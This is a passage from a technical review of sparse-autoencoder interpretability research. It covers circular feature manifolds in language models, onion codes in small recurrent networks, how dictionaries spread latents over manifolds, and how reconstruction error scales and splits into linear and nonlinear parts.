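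They grouped a dictionary's latents by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plots for three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

The circles also affect what the models output. Engels et al. asked models questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Mistral's representation of "very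 early on Monday" also lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle. GPT-2 has the weekday circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

The circles are still linear in Olah's sense. Their radius varies with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

It is less clear how common such features are. In a comment on Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), one of the co-authors wrote that they had looked at about 2,000 groups of latents in Mistral and found only the days and months clearly interesting. They judged the groups by eye from two-dimensional plots, so they could easily have missed higher-dimensional shapes.

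Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, chose known concepts, wrote prompts that varied one at a time, and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Years formed a helix and colours a curved bowl, while temperatures and ages formed lines. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "hot". Curved features therefore aren't limited to calendar concepts, but prompts designed to vary one concept can't be used to estimate what share of a model's features are curved.

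### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

A circular feature lies in its own plane, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in which features do not have separate subspaces. They trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores everything it remembers in one vector, its hidden state.

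Networks with hidden states of 512 or 1,024 numbers learned a linear solution, with a separate subspace for each position. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between two sequences produced the expected output 91% and 100% of the time. In networks with hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers, such swaps almost never worked.

The small networks gave a token the same direction at every position and marked the position by scale. In a simplified version with scales of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the sequence "b, a, b" becomes

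$$1\,e_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_a + \tfrac{1}{4}\,e_b = 1.25\,e_b + 0.5\,e_a$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the directions of the two tokens. To read the sequence back, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, removes that layer and continues with the next, like peeling an onion. Csordás and colleagues tested this account by adding suitably scaled differences between token vectors to the hidden state. The edit replaced the intended token 83% of the time in the smallest networks and 87% in the next size up. Probes that tried to read all positions at once failed, even when they were non-linear, whereas probes that peeled off one token at a time succeeded.

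A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the simplified code perfectly with one latent per token. The exact strengths would then encode the order of the tokens, and no latent would represent "b in third position". A very wide dictionary could instead have a latent for every sequence, but there are about 20 trillion sequences of nine tokens.

The onion code is a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about large language models. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and the code is useful only for reading a list back in a fixed order. The larger recurrent networks had room for linear codes and used them. Csordás and colleagues argue, however, that large language models may be under similar pressure to use non-linear codes, because they have an enormous number of features and a comparatively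 small residual stream.

### How a dictionary divides its latents

Circles are the better-supported case, so the practical question is how many latents they take up. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) answer it by adapting Ari Brill's 2024 model of why larger neural networks perform better.

Let $p_i$ be the fraction of activations that contain feature $i$, and let $n_i$ be the number of latents that the dictionary devotes to it. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The errors for different features then simply add up:

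$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $N$ is the dictionary width, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on feature $i$ when it is present, including the sparsity penalty. Training then divides the $N$ latents among the features. The assumption of perpendicular subspaces cannot hold exactly under superposition, and Michaud and colleagues make it only to keep the problem tractable.

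Suppose first that every feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent is enough for each feature, so the best dictionary covers the $N$ most common ones. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from the missing features is

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means frequencies fall off faster. In this case, larger dictionaries work as hoped, because each extra latent captures a new feature.

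A manifold can keep benefiting from extra latents. Michaud and colleagues model this with $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$ for every feature, where a small $\beta$ means the loss falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling a feature's latents cuts its loss by only about 7%. But if the feature is common, even this small improvement may reduce the total loss more than finding a rare feature would.

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss, so the last latent must bring the same gain everywhere:

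$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the width. Let $D$ be the number of features that the dictionary finds. The last of them has about one latent, so $\kappa = D^{\gamma}$. Adding up all the latents gives

$$N \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

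### When extra latents stop finding features

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant as $D$ grows. The width $N$ is then proportional to $D^{\gamma}$, which means that

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is about 0.73. Multiplying the number of latents by 10 therefore multiplies the number of features found by about 5.4, and 1,000 times as many latents gives about 158 times as many features. The number of features found keeps growing, but common manifolds take up an increasing share of the dictionary.

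If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this gives $D \approx (1-\gamma)N$, so the number of features rises in proportion to width, with more than one latent per feature on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the dictionary finds about one feature for every four latents.

The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ when $\beta$ is smaller and as $N^{-\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is smaller. Both are smooth power laws, so the error curve does not show which of these regimes a dictionary is in. The error can fall steadily even when almost all of the dictionary's new latents go to manifolds it has already found.

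A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only about 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

We can check this result by hand. The dictionary should stop adding latents to the manifold when the next one would gain less than finding a new feature. If $n_1$ is the number of latents on the manifold, this happens at

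$$\beta\, n_1^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 million latents, the solution is about 3.3 million features. The equation has the same exponent as before, so one sufficiently common manifold can limit feature discovery as much as many manifolds can.

### Tiling a circle

The power law for the loss is an assumption, so Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds to measure how the loss falls. In their simplest experiment, the data were points on a circle of radius 1. Four latents can reconstruct every point, but the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens. As latents were added, each was active on a shorter arc, and together they tiled the circle.

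The gain can come entirely from the L1 penalty on latent strengths. With latents pointing up, down, left and right, a point at 45 degrees needs two strengths of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. A latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. Suppose there are $n$ evenly spaced latents and each point is reconstructed exactly from its two nearest. The average total strength is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

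This equals 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. So although tiling a circle lowers the loss, the useful gains run out fairly soon.

Higher-dimensional spheres can absorb many more latents. Some that Michaud and colleagues tested could absorb at least 10,000 without the loss levelling off. For spheres of dimension six to eight, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough for tiling to be a serious problem.

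The same experiments also give the best reason to doubt that real dictionaries behave this way. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The dictionary had probably learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. Varying distance is more realistic, since a feature's intensity usually varies, as it does for the weekday circle in GPT-2.

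### How the encoder affects tiling

A likely reason for the difference is the shape of the region where a latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that for ReLU and JumpReLU latents this region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of radius 1, the boundary can cut off a narrow arc, for example 15 degrees either side of the latent's direction. The same boundary cuts off 61 degrees either side at radius 2, and at radius 0.5 the latent is never active. So ReLU latents can tile a thin ring but can't pick out narrow slices of a disc.

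TopK autoencoders may behave differently. If the offsets are small, doubling an activation roughly doubles every latent's score, so the same latents stay in the top $k$. Which latents are active then depends mostly on the activation's angle, so TopK latents could divide a disc into slices. Michaud and colleagues used ReLU and JumpReLU in their experiments with varying distance from the origin, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

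Hindupur and colleagues argue more generally that every encoder has a built-in assumption about the geometry of features. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for a feature with more dimensions, but they can only separate features with a flat boundary. TopK can handle some curved boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits features that all have the same dimension. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to avoid both restrictions, and in their experiments it found concepts that the standard types missed. But Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at least 84% for the standard types.

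*From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder in another way. Its autoencoder, MP-SAE, picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats this on the remainder. Each step is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on earlier choices, so the full encoder can find features that you can't recover with a single linear map. On synthetic trees of concepts, MP-SAE preserved relationships within and between levels that other autoencoders distorted.

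This resembles peeling an onion code, but it would not fully decode one. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are orthogonal, MP-SAE would remove all of $e_b$ from $1.25\,e_b + 0.5\,e_a$ in one step and lose the fact that "b" occurred twice. The tests of MP-SAE on real networks used vision and vision-language models, so they provide little evidence about text.

### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds, but they offer some rough estimates. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fell with a slope of −0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of about 32,000.

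They conclude that $\alpha$ might be between 0.5 and 0.7. But their own formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would put $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. The model assumes a positive $\alpha$, and such a shallow slope can't continue indefinitely because the frequencies would sum to infinity. Over the measured range, however, it would favour the regime in which the number of learned features grows as fast as the dictionary's width, because rare features would still be common enough to be worth representing with latents.

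Neither reading is reliable, since a latent's frequency may differ from the frequency of any feature. Tiling itself would distort the measurement by replacing one common feature with many latents that are each active less often.

Another way to estimate $\alpha$ is to assume that language models improve with size because they learn more features, and to infer $\alpha$ from the rate of improvement. Michaud and colleagues, who call this highly speculative, cite measured exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. With $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would find 9.6 times as many features if $\alpha$ were 0.07, 6.1 times if it were 0.34 and 4.1 times if it were 0.7. Within the range of published guesses, tiling could therefore reduce the number of features found negligibly or severely, and the reduction would largely disappear if most manifolds saturated early.

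A more direct test is to look for crowded directions. If thousands of latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, many should point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, where 1 means the same direction. In the dictionary they examined closely, which had about 262,000 latents, these neighbours were all dead. These dead latents may be left over from an attempt at tiling early in training.

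This is evidence against dense tiling of simple curves, but not against tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds. Among a thousand random directions in an eight-dimensional space, nearest neighbours would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.9. Many latents could therefore tile a higher-dimensional manifold without producing the near-duplicates that the test detects.

### Reconstructing a curve without recognising it

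A dictionary can reconstruct a manifold well, yet a person examining its latents may not be able to tell that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore define capture more strictly than low error. A dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans in the surrounding space. Tiling does not meet this definition, and they distinguish two forms of it. In shattering, different regions of the manifold have almost entirely different latents. In dilution, neighbouring regions share some latents, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

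They tested these definitions on artificial data containing 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. The TopK dictionaries had a fixed width of 512 latents, and the outcome depended on how many were active. With very few active latents, the manifolds shattered. About four captured them best, and larger numbers led to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that low reconstruction error guarantees that a dictionary captures a manifold under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain a suitable small group of latents, its directions must barely overlap, and the encoder must be close to ideal. For a manifold in a plane, any two directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/3. Eight latents tiling a circle violate this condition, since neighbours 45 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.71. Widening a dictionary can therefore move it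 further from the theorem's conditions if the extra latents are used for tiling.

On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of autoencoder with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, a pattern they call dilution. The published curve is an average across manifolds and types of autoencoder, so it does not show whether doubling the width increased or reduced dilution.

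Many of the latents for years were active every ten years, on a particular final digit, and others responded to a decade. Together they located each year on the helix, but someone reading their labels would see only a list of digits and decades. Goodfire, the company behind the research, gives a similar example for temperature in its own account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent was labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and another, at the opposite end of the same manifold, was about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the latents lie on the same temperature scale.

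Dictionaries can also fragment concepts that aren't curved. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) studies this in DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches. Standard autoencoders often used several latents for one object and left holes in the area the object covered. The paper traces part of the problem to the training loss, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't favor one latent that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces.

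The proposed remedy encourages neighbouring patches to share latents. It improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. In DINOv2, it produced latents that matched whole regions more closely, though it reconstructed fine detail less well. A wider dictionary trained with the old loss would have the same limitation. However, the experiments concern images, and word order in text is a different kind of structure from the layout of a picture.

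### Putting the pieces back together

If the latents collectively contain the whole manifold, grouping them after training may reveal it. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked, controlling for how often each is active and for their links to other latents. Links are strong both among latents that capture a manifold together, which tend to be active at the same time, and among latents that shatter it, which tend to exclude one another.

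The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. The shape of a given manifold was very similar across dictionaries even though their individual latents matched poorly, which suggests that the shape comes from the language model and not from the autoencoder.

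However, there is no settled way to choose the groups. In a small comparison, with three latents from each of three manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by joint activity separated the manifolds well, while grouping them by similarity of direction did not. But in the search that found the weekday circles, similarity of direction worked and a simpler measure of joint activity produced nothing interesting. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because many latents respond to several things and blur the groups. Goodfire is developing architectures to find manifolds directly.

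Mendel argues that even perfect reconstruction and an accurate label for every latent would leave part of the activation space unexplained. If someone rebuilt the space from a list of its features and when each is active, giving the features random, nearly perpendicular directions, the new space would lose the calendar order of the weekdays. A model that relied on the weekday circle could no longer use it. This conflicts with the superposition hypothesis, which implies that the list should be enough because the exact placement of the directions carries no further meaning.

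Including the dictionary's directions in the description would restore the order. Mendel replies that a large table of numbers is not an explanation, any more than the model's own weights are. A description could also include the correlations between features. One reader, who strongly agreed with Mendel, noted that a full set of correlations fixes the whole arrangement apart from its overall rotation, so one could object that the circles merely show correlations. But this reader took the superposition hypothesis to say that only the total interference with each feature matters, not which other features cause it, and considered that version falsified. Another reader thought that allowing the correlations concedes the point, because they are nearly equivalent to the directions. Adding latents does not help, because a longer list of labels still leaves out how the directions are arranged.

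## Measured reconstruction error as dictionaries grow

If a dictionary lacks only rare features, its error in reconstructing activations should approach zero as it widens. In published measurements, the error falls steadily, but the fitted curves level off well above zero. Researchers have attributed the remaining error to rare features, noise, encoder mistakes and non-linear structure, which can be hard to tell apart.

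### A power law plus a constant

Gao and colleagues measured the fall on GPT-4, with TopK autoencoders on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They trained each dictionary until it stopped improving, then fitted the FVU as a function of the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$. With their fitted values, the law is approximately

$$\text{FVU}(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

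The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term does not depend on width. Gao and colleagues call it the irreducible loss and report that including it made the fit substantially better. The formula gives these values:

| Active latents ($k$) | Width exponent | Constant | FVU at 65,536 latents | FVU at 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
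| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With 32 active latents, the constant makes up less than half of the error at the smaller width and two-thirds of it at the larger one. But the published plot of this law covers widths from around 10,000 to 100,000, so the last column is an extrapolation.

A second fit covers much wider dictionaries, up to the one with 16 million latents. Here Gao and colleagues looked for the lowest error at each training budget, without waiting for convergence. If $C$ is the budget as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining compute, the result is

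$$\text{FVU} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

This constant is about half as large as the others. The first law would reach 0.09 only with hundreds of thousands of active latents, and the representation would then no longer be sparse. So both fits support including a constant, but they give different values for it. Gao and colleagues also have doubts about the second method, because a wider dictionary gives the autoencoder more ways to describe each activation, which makes a low error easier to reach.

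"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also reports that larger language models in the GPT-4 family need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as width increases. A dictionary wide enough for one model may therefore be too small for a larger one.

### What could produce a constant

Gao and colleagues did not expect a constant. They tentatively suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, some unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress. Shi and colleagues point to a control experiment that supports this. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2's activations, the width exponent was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, a dictionary 1,000 times wider would cut the error on the activations by 83% and the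 error on the noise by only 24%. The error on a mixture of the two would look like a power law that flattens out.

The constant is better understood as a part of the error that falls too slowly to notice at the widths anyone has trained. It cannot be a strict limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary could hold one latent for every possible activation. Interaction terms are one of several things other than noise that could behave this way, since they need many active latents as well as a wide dictionary. Consistent with this, the constant falls as $k$ rises. But it falls by only about a fifth when $k$ goes from 32 to 512, and dense noise would also become easier to fit with more active latents.

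Shi and colleagues warn that the proven minimum for the total overlap between feature directions does not show that superposition causes the constant. That result concerns how well a linear map can recover the strengths of features, whereas the constant concerns how well a non-linear autoencoder can rebuild the activation. Feature manifolds do not produce a constant in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, because tiling them slows the fall in error without stopping it.

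### The case for rare features

The optimistic reading is that dictionaries are still far too small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

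To see which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. For each concept, they ran a prompt that named it and took the five most active latents. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million living latents, so that frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion living latents for an even chance.

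This is good evidence that wider dictionaries gain latents for rarer concepts in a predictable order. It is weaker evidence about reconstruction error, because a dictionary may still reconstruct a concept well without a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State.

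In Anthropic's note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?" (2024), Olah suggests that extremely rare features could be the vast majority of all features. They might include features for obscure places and people, and features that are each used to recall one memorised piece of text. Olah compares them to dark matter in astronomy, which researchers know only through its effects. Olah thinks that finding the rarest may take much more efficient methods, but concedes that each of these features matters less than a common one.

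Rare features could still add up to a large error, but whether they would produce a constant error term depends on their frequencies. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Suppose a model has 10 billion such features, and each adds the same error whenever it occurs but is missing from the dictionary. The error of a dictionary with $n$ latents is then proportional to $\ln(10^{10}/n)$. Going from 16,384 latents to 64 times as many would cut the error by 31%, and another 64-fold increase would cut the remaining error by 45%. The percentage reduction would therefore grow with width, whereas a constant term would make it shrink.

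If most of the error instead came from billions of features that were about equally rare, no dictionary yet trained would cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and the curve would look flat. Rare features can therefore look like a constant error, and a scaling curve alone is not enough to tell them apart from noise or non-linear structure.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of them from Gemma Scope. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

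The first regression predicted the squared length of the error vector from the activation. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in every case. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the language model's loss, did much worse except in the first few layers.

Missing linear features would produce this result. Suppose the error consists of two features with perpendicular directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, with strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The error's dot product with $2y_1 + 3y_2$ is then 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which equals the error's squared length in each case. The prediction becomes less accurate if the strengths vary or the directions overlap. For perpendicular features whose strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, Engels and colleagues calculate that the correlation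 drops to about 0.73.

The second regression predicted the whole error vector and explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over the vector's entries. Shi and colleagues point out that this average weights every entry equally, so it may differ from the share of the total error that the regression predicts. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 both made the error less predictable.

The map did more than correct for shrinkage in Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If it had only done that, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

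### The part that does not shrink

Write $Bx$ for the best linear prediction of the error $x - \hat{x}$, leaving out the constant offset. Engels and colleagues add this prediction to the reconstruction and measure what is still missing:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the activation's variance that $\hat{x} + Bx$ explains. If a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30 and the map predicts half of the error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15.

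The effect of width was examined most closely in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have the most dictionaries. In both layers, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, and it fell when L0 rose. Almost all of the improvement from wider dictionaries was a reduction in linear error.

For layer 20, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total error as

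$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million, where the nonlinear error, treated as constant across widths, accounts for 85% of the total. At the smaller width, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal. Engels and colleagues drew a horizontal line through the measured nonlinear FVU and extended both this line and the total error curve to larger widths. The total error curve levels off above the line, which would leave some linear error even in an extremely wide dictionary. They therefore divide the error into a part from absent features, which more latents would capture, and linear and nonlinear parts that would remain.

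The pattern holds for individual tokens as well as on average. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error on the same token well, though less well as the gap in width grew. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error changed little. Wider and narrower dictionaries thus reconstruct largely the same tokens poorly. This is consistent with non-linear structure that persists as width grows, but tokens that contain many very rare features would also be hard to reconstruct at every width.

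Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two parts differ in kind. They trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. The one trained on the nonlinear error reached an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error. Its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable, measured by how well Llama 3.1 70B could use a written description of a latent to predict where it would be active. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. From these results, they conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a wider dictionary could learn.

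The differences are all in the same direction, but they are modest. A new dictionary could explain 41% of the nonlinear error's variance, against 46% for the linear error. We might expect a much wider gap if the linear error were made of ordinary missing features and the nonlinear error of something that no sparse sum can express.

### What the nonlinear error measures

A little algebra, which is a derivation from the definition and not a published result, shows why nonlinear error need not come from non-linear structure in the language model. The best linear prediction of $x$ from $x$ is $x$ itself, so the best linear prediction of $x - \hat{x}$ is $x$ minus the best linear prediction of the reconstruction. If $Cx$ is that prediction of the reconstruction, then $B = I - C$ and

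$$x - \hat{x} - Bx = -(\hat{x} - Cx)$$

Apart from its sign, the nonlinear error is the part of the autoencoder's output that is not a linear function of its input. Engels and colleagues find that the reconstruction predicts half of the nonlinear error's variance, but warn that this figure may mislead because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction.

An autoencoder with a linear encoder, such as principal component analysis, therefore has no nonlinear error, however large its total error. A sparse autoencoder can have a large nonlinear error even when the activation is perfectly linear. Suppose the activation contains a single feature along one direction, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the latent reconstructs strengths above 0.5 exactly but outputs zero below that. The FVU is then 0.5 and the nonlinear FVU is 0.25, although the only non-linearity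 is the latent's threshold.

A missed interaction can also be part of the linear error. In the earlier example $x = au + bv + ab\,w$, a linear map can recover the product $ab$ from the activation if $w$ is linearly independent of $u$ and $v$. A dictionary that captures everything except the product then leaves the error $ab\,w$, which is a linear function of the activation. Products of features would contribute to the nonlinear error mainly when their directions are too crowded for a linear map to recover them, and ordinary features contribute to it under the same conditions.

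The measurement is still useful. A linear correction cannot increase the error on the data used to fit it, so nonlinear FVU is in effect a lower bound on a dictionary's total FVU. If nonlinear FVU really stays constant as dictionaries grow, widening them will not bring total FVU below that level. Finding the cause requires other evidence. One possibility is that all dictionaries with 60 active latents make similar mistakes about which weak features to leave out, whatever their width. That would also explain why the nonlinear error falls when L0 rises.

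### The authors' model of the error

Engels and colleagues propose a similar explanation in an appendix. They start from the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis and write the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a remainder:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of linear features in the language model, $y_i$ is a feature's vector and $w_i$ its strength. The dense remainder could be noise, a non-linear code such as the onion representations in recurrent networks, or anything else that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace. If the dictionary learns approximate versions $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$ of the $m$ most common features, its error has three parts:

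$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big) + \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i$$

The last sum contains the features missing from the dictionary. The middle sum, which Engels and colleagues call introduced error, comes from the autoencoder getting a feature's direction or strength wrong.

To test which estimate captures each part, they built activations of known composition by treating a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations and passing them through the same autoencoder again. They removed latents to imitate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and added Gaussian noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of introduced error, which came from what the linear map failed to predict, correlated at 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. The estimate of the dense part,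 which came from the linear error that remains at large widths, correlated at 0.98 with the input noise.

On this account, the autoencoder itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. The language model's non-linear features belong to the dense part, most of which counts as linear error. This is almost the opposite of what the names suggest. The account is also more cautious than the paper's main text, which raises the possibility that the nonlinear error consists of non-linear transformations of linear features, and that sparse autoencoders may never learn these transformations.

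The test has a weakness: it assumes that activations resemble sums of latents, and it failed when Engels and colleagues used random directions instead. They added up about 100 active vectors at a time, drawn from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, and hid some of them to imitate absent features. Without noise, the linear map should have recovered the hidden part equally well however much they hid, but it did worst when they hid an intermediate share. Absent linear features in superposition can therefore produce error that the regression cannot predict.

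They suspect that random vectors are a poor stand-in for real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers some support, finding that small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, while activations assembled from latents lack this stability even when they imitate the statistics and geometry of real ones. Real activations thus have structure that neither kind of synthetic data reproduces, so it remains uncertain how much of the nonlinear error comes from introduced error.

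Overlap between feature directions can also cause errors when the encoder uses the correct directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves this for an encoder that uses each feature's true direction and has no thresholds. If only one feature is present, every latent whose direction overlaps positively with it also activates, in proportion to the overlap. For example, if 20 other latents each overlap with the feature by 0.05 and are perpendicular to one another, together they add a squared error of $20 \times 0.05^2$, or 5% of the feature's own squared length. A threshold would remove these activations, but it would also remove those of genuine features that are weak.

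### A stronger encoder

At least some of an encoder's error should be avoidable. A sparse autoencoder chooses its latents with the same quick rule for every activation, one matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. A separate search for each activation can find a better combination of latents from the same dictionary. The difference in reconstruction error between the two methods is called the amortisation gap.

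Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time and readjusts the strengths of those already chosen. They kept the decoder fixed and gave the algorithm the same number of active latents as the original encoder used on each activation. Across the layer 20 dictionaries with L0 near 60, this cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They suggest that pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

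This counts against the idea that poor encoding causes most of the non-linear error, but does not rule it out. Gradient pursuit is greedy, so a bad early choice can lead it away from the best combination of latents. The decoder also learned its directions alongside the original encoder, and a dictionary trained with a better encoder might learn different directions. Pursuit also has to pick about 60 latents and leave out the rest, and any such selection is a non-linear function of the activation.

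Dictionary outputs from elsewhere in the model predicted slightly more of the nonlinear error. Those for the preceding layer's residual stream, attention block and MLP each predicted between 4% and 14% of it. Some of what looks unpredictable at one layer is therefore available in linear form just before it. Predicting the error from products of latent strengths, as some experiments with interaction terms do, would test for interactions more directly.

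### Other layers and later measurements

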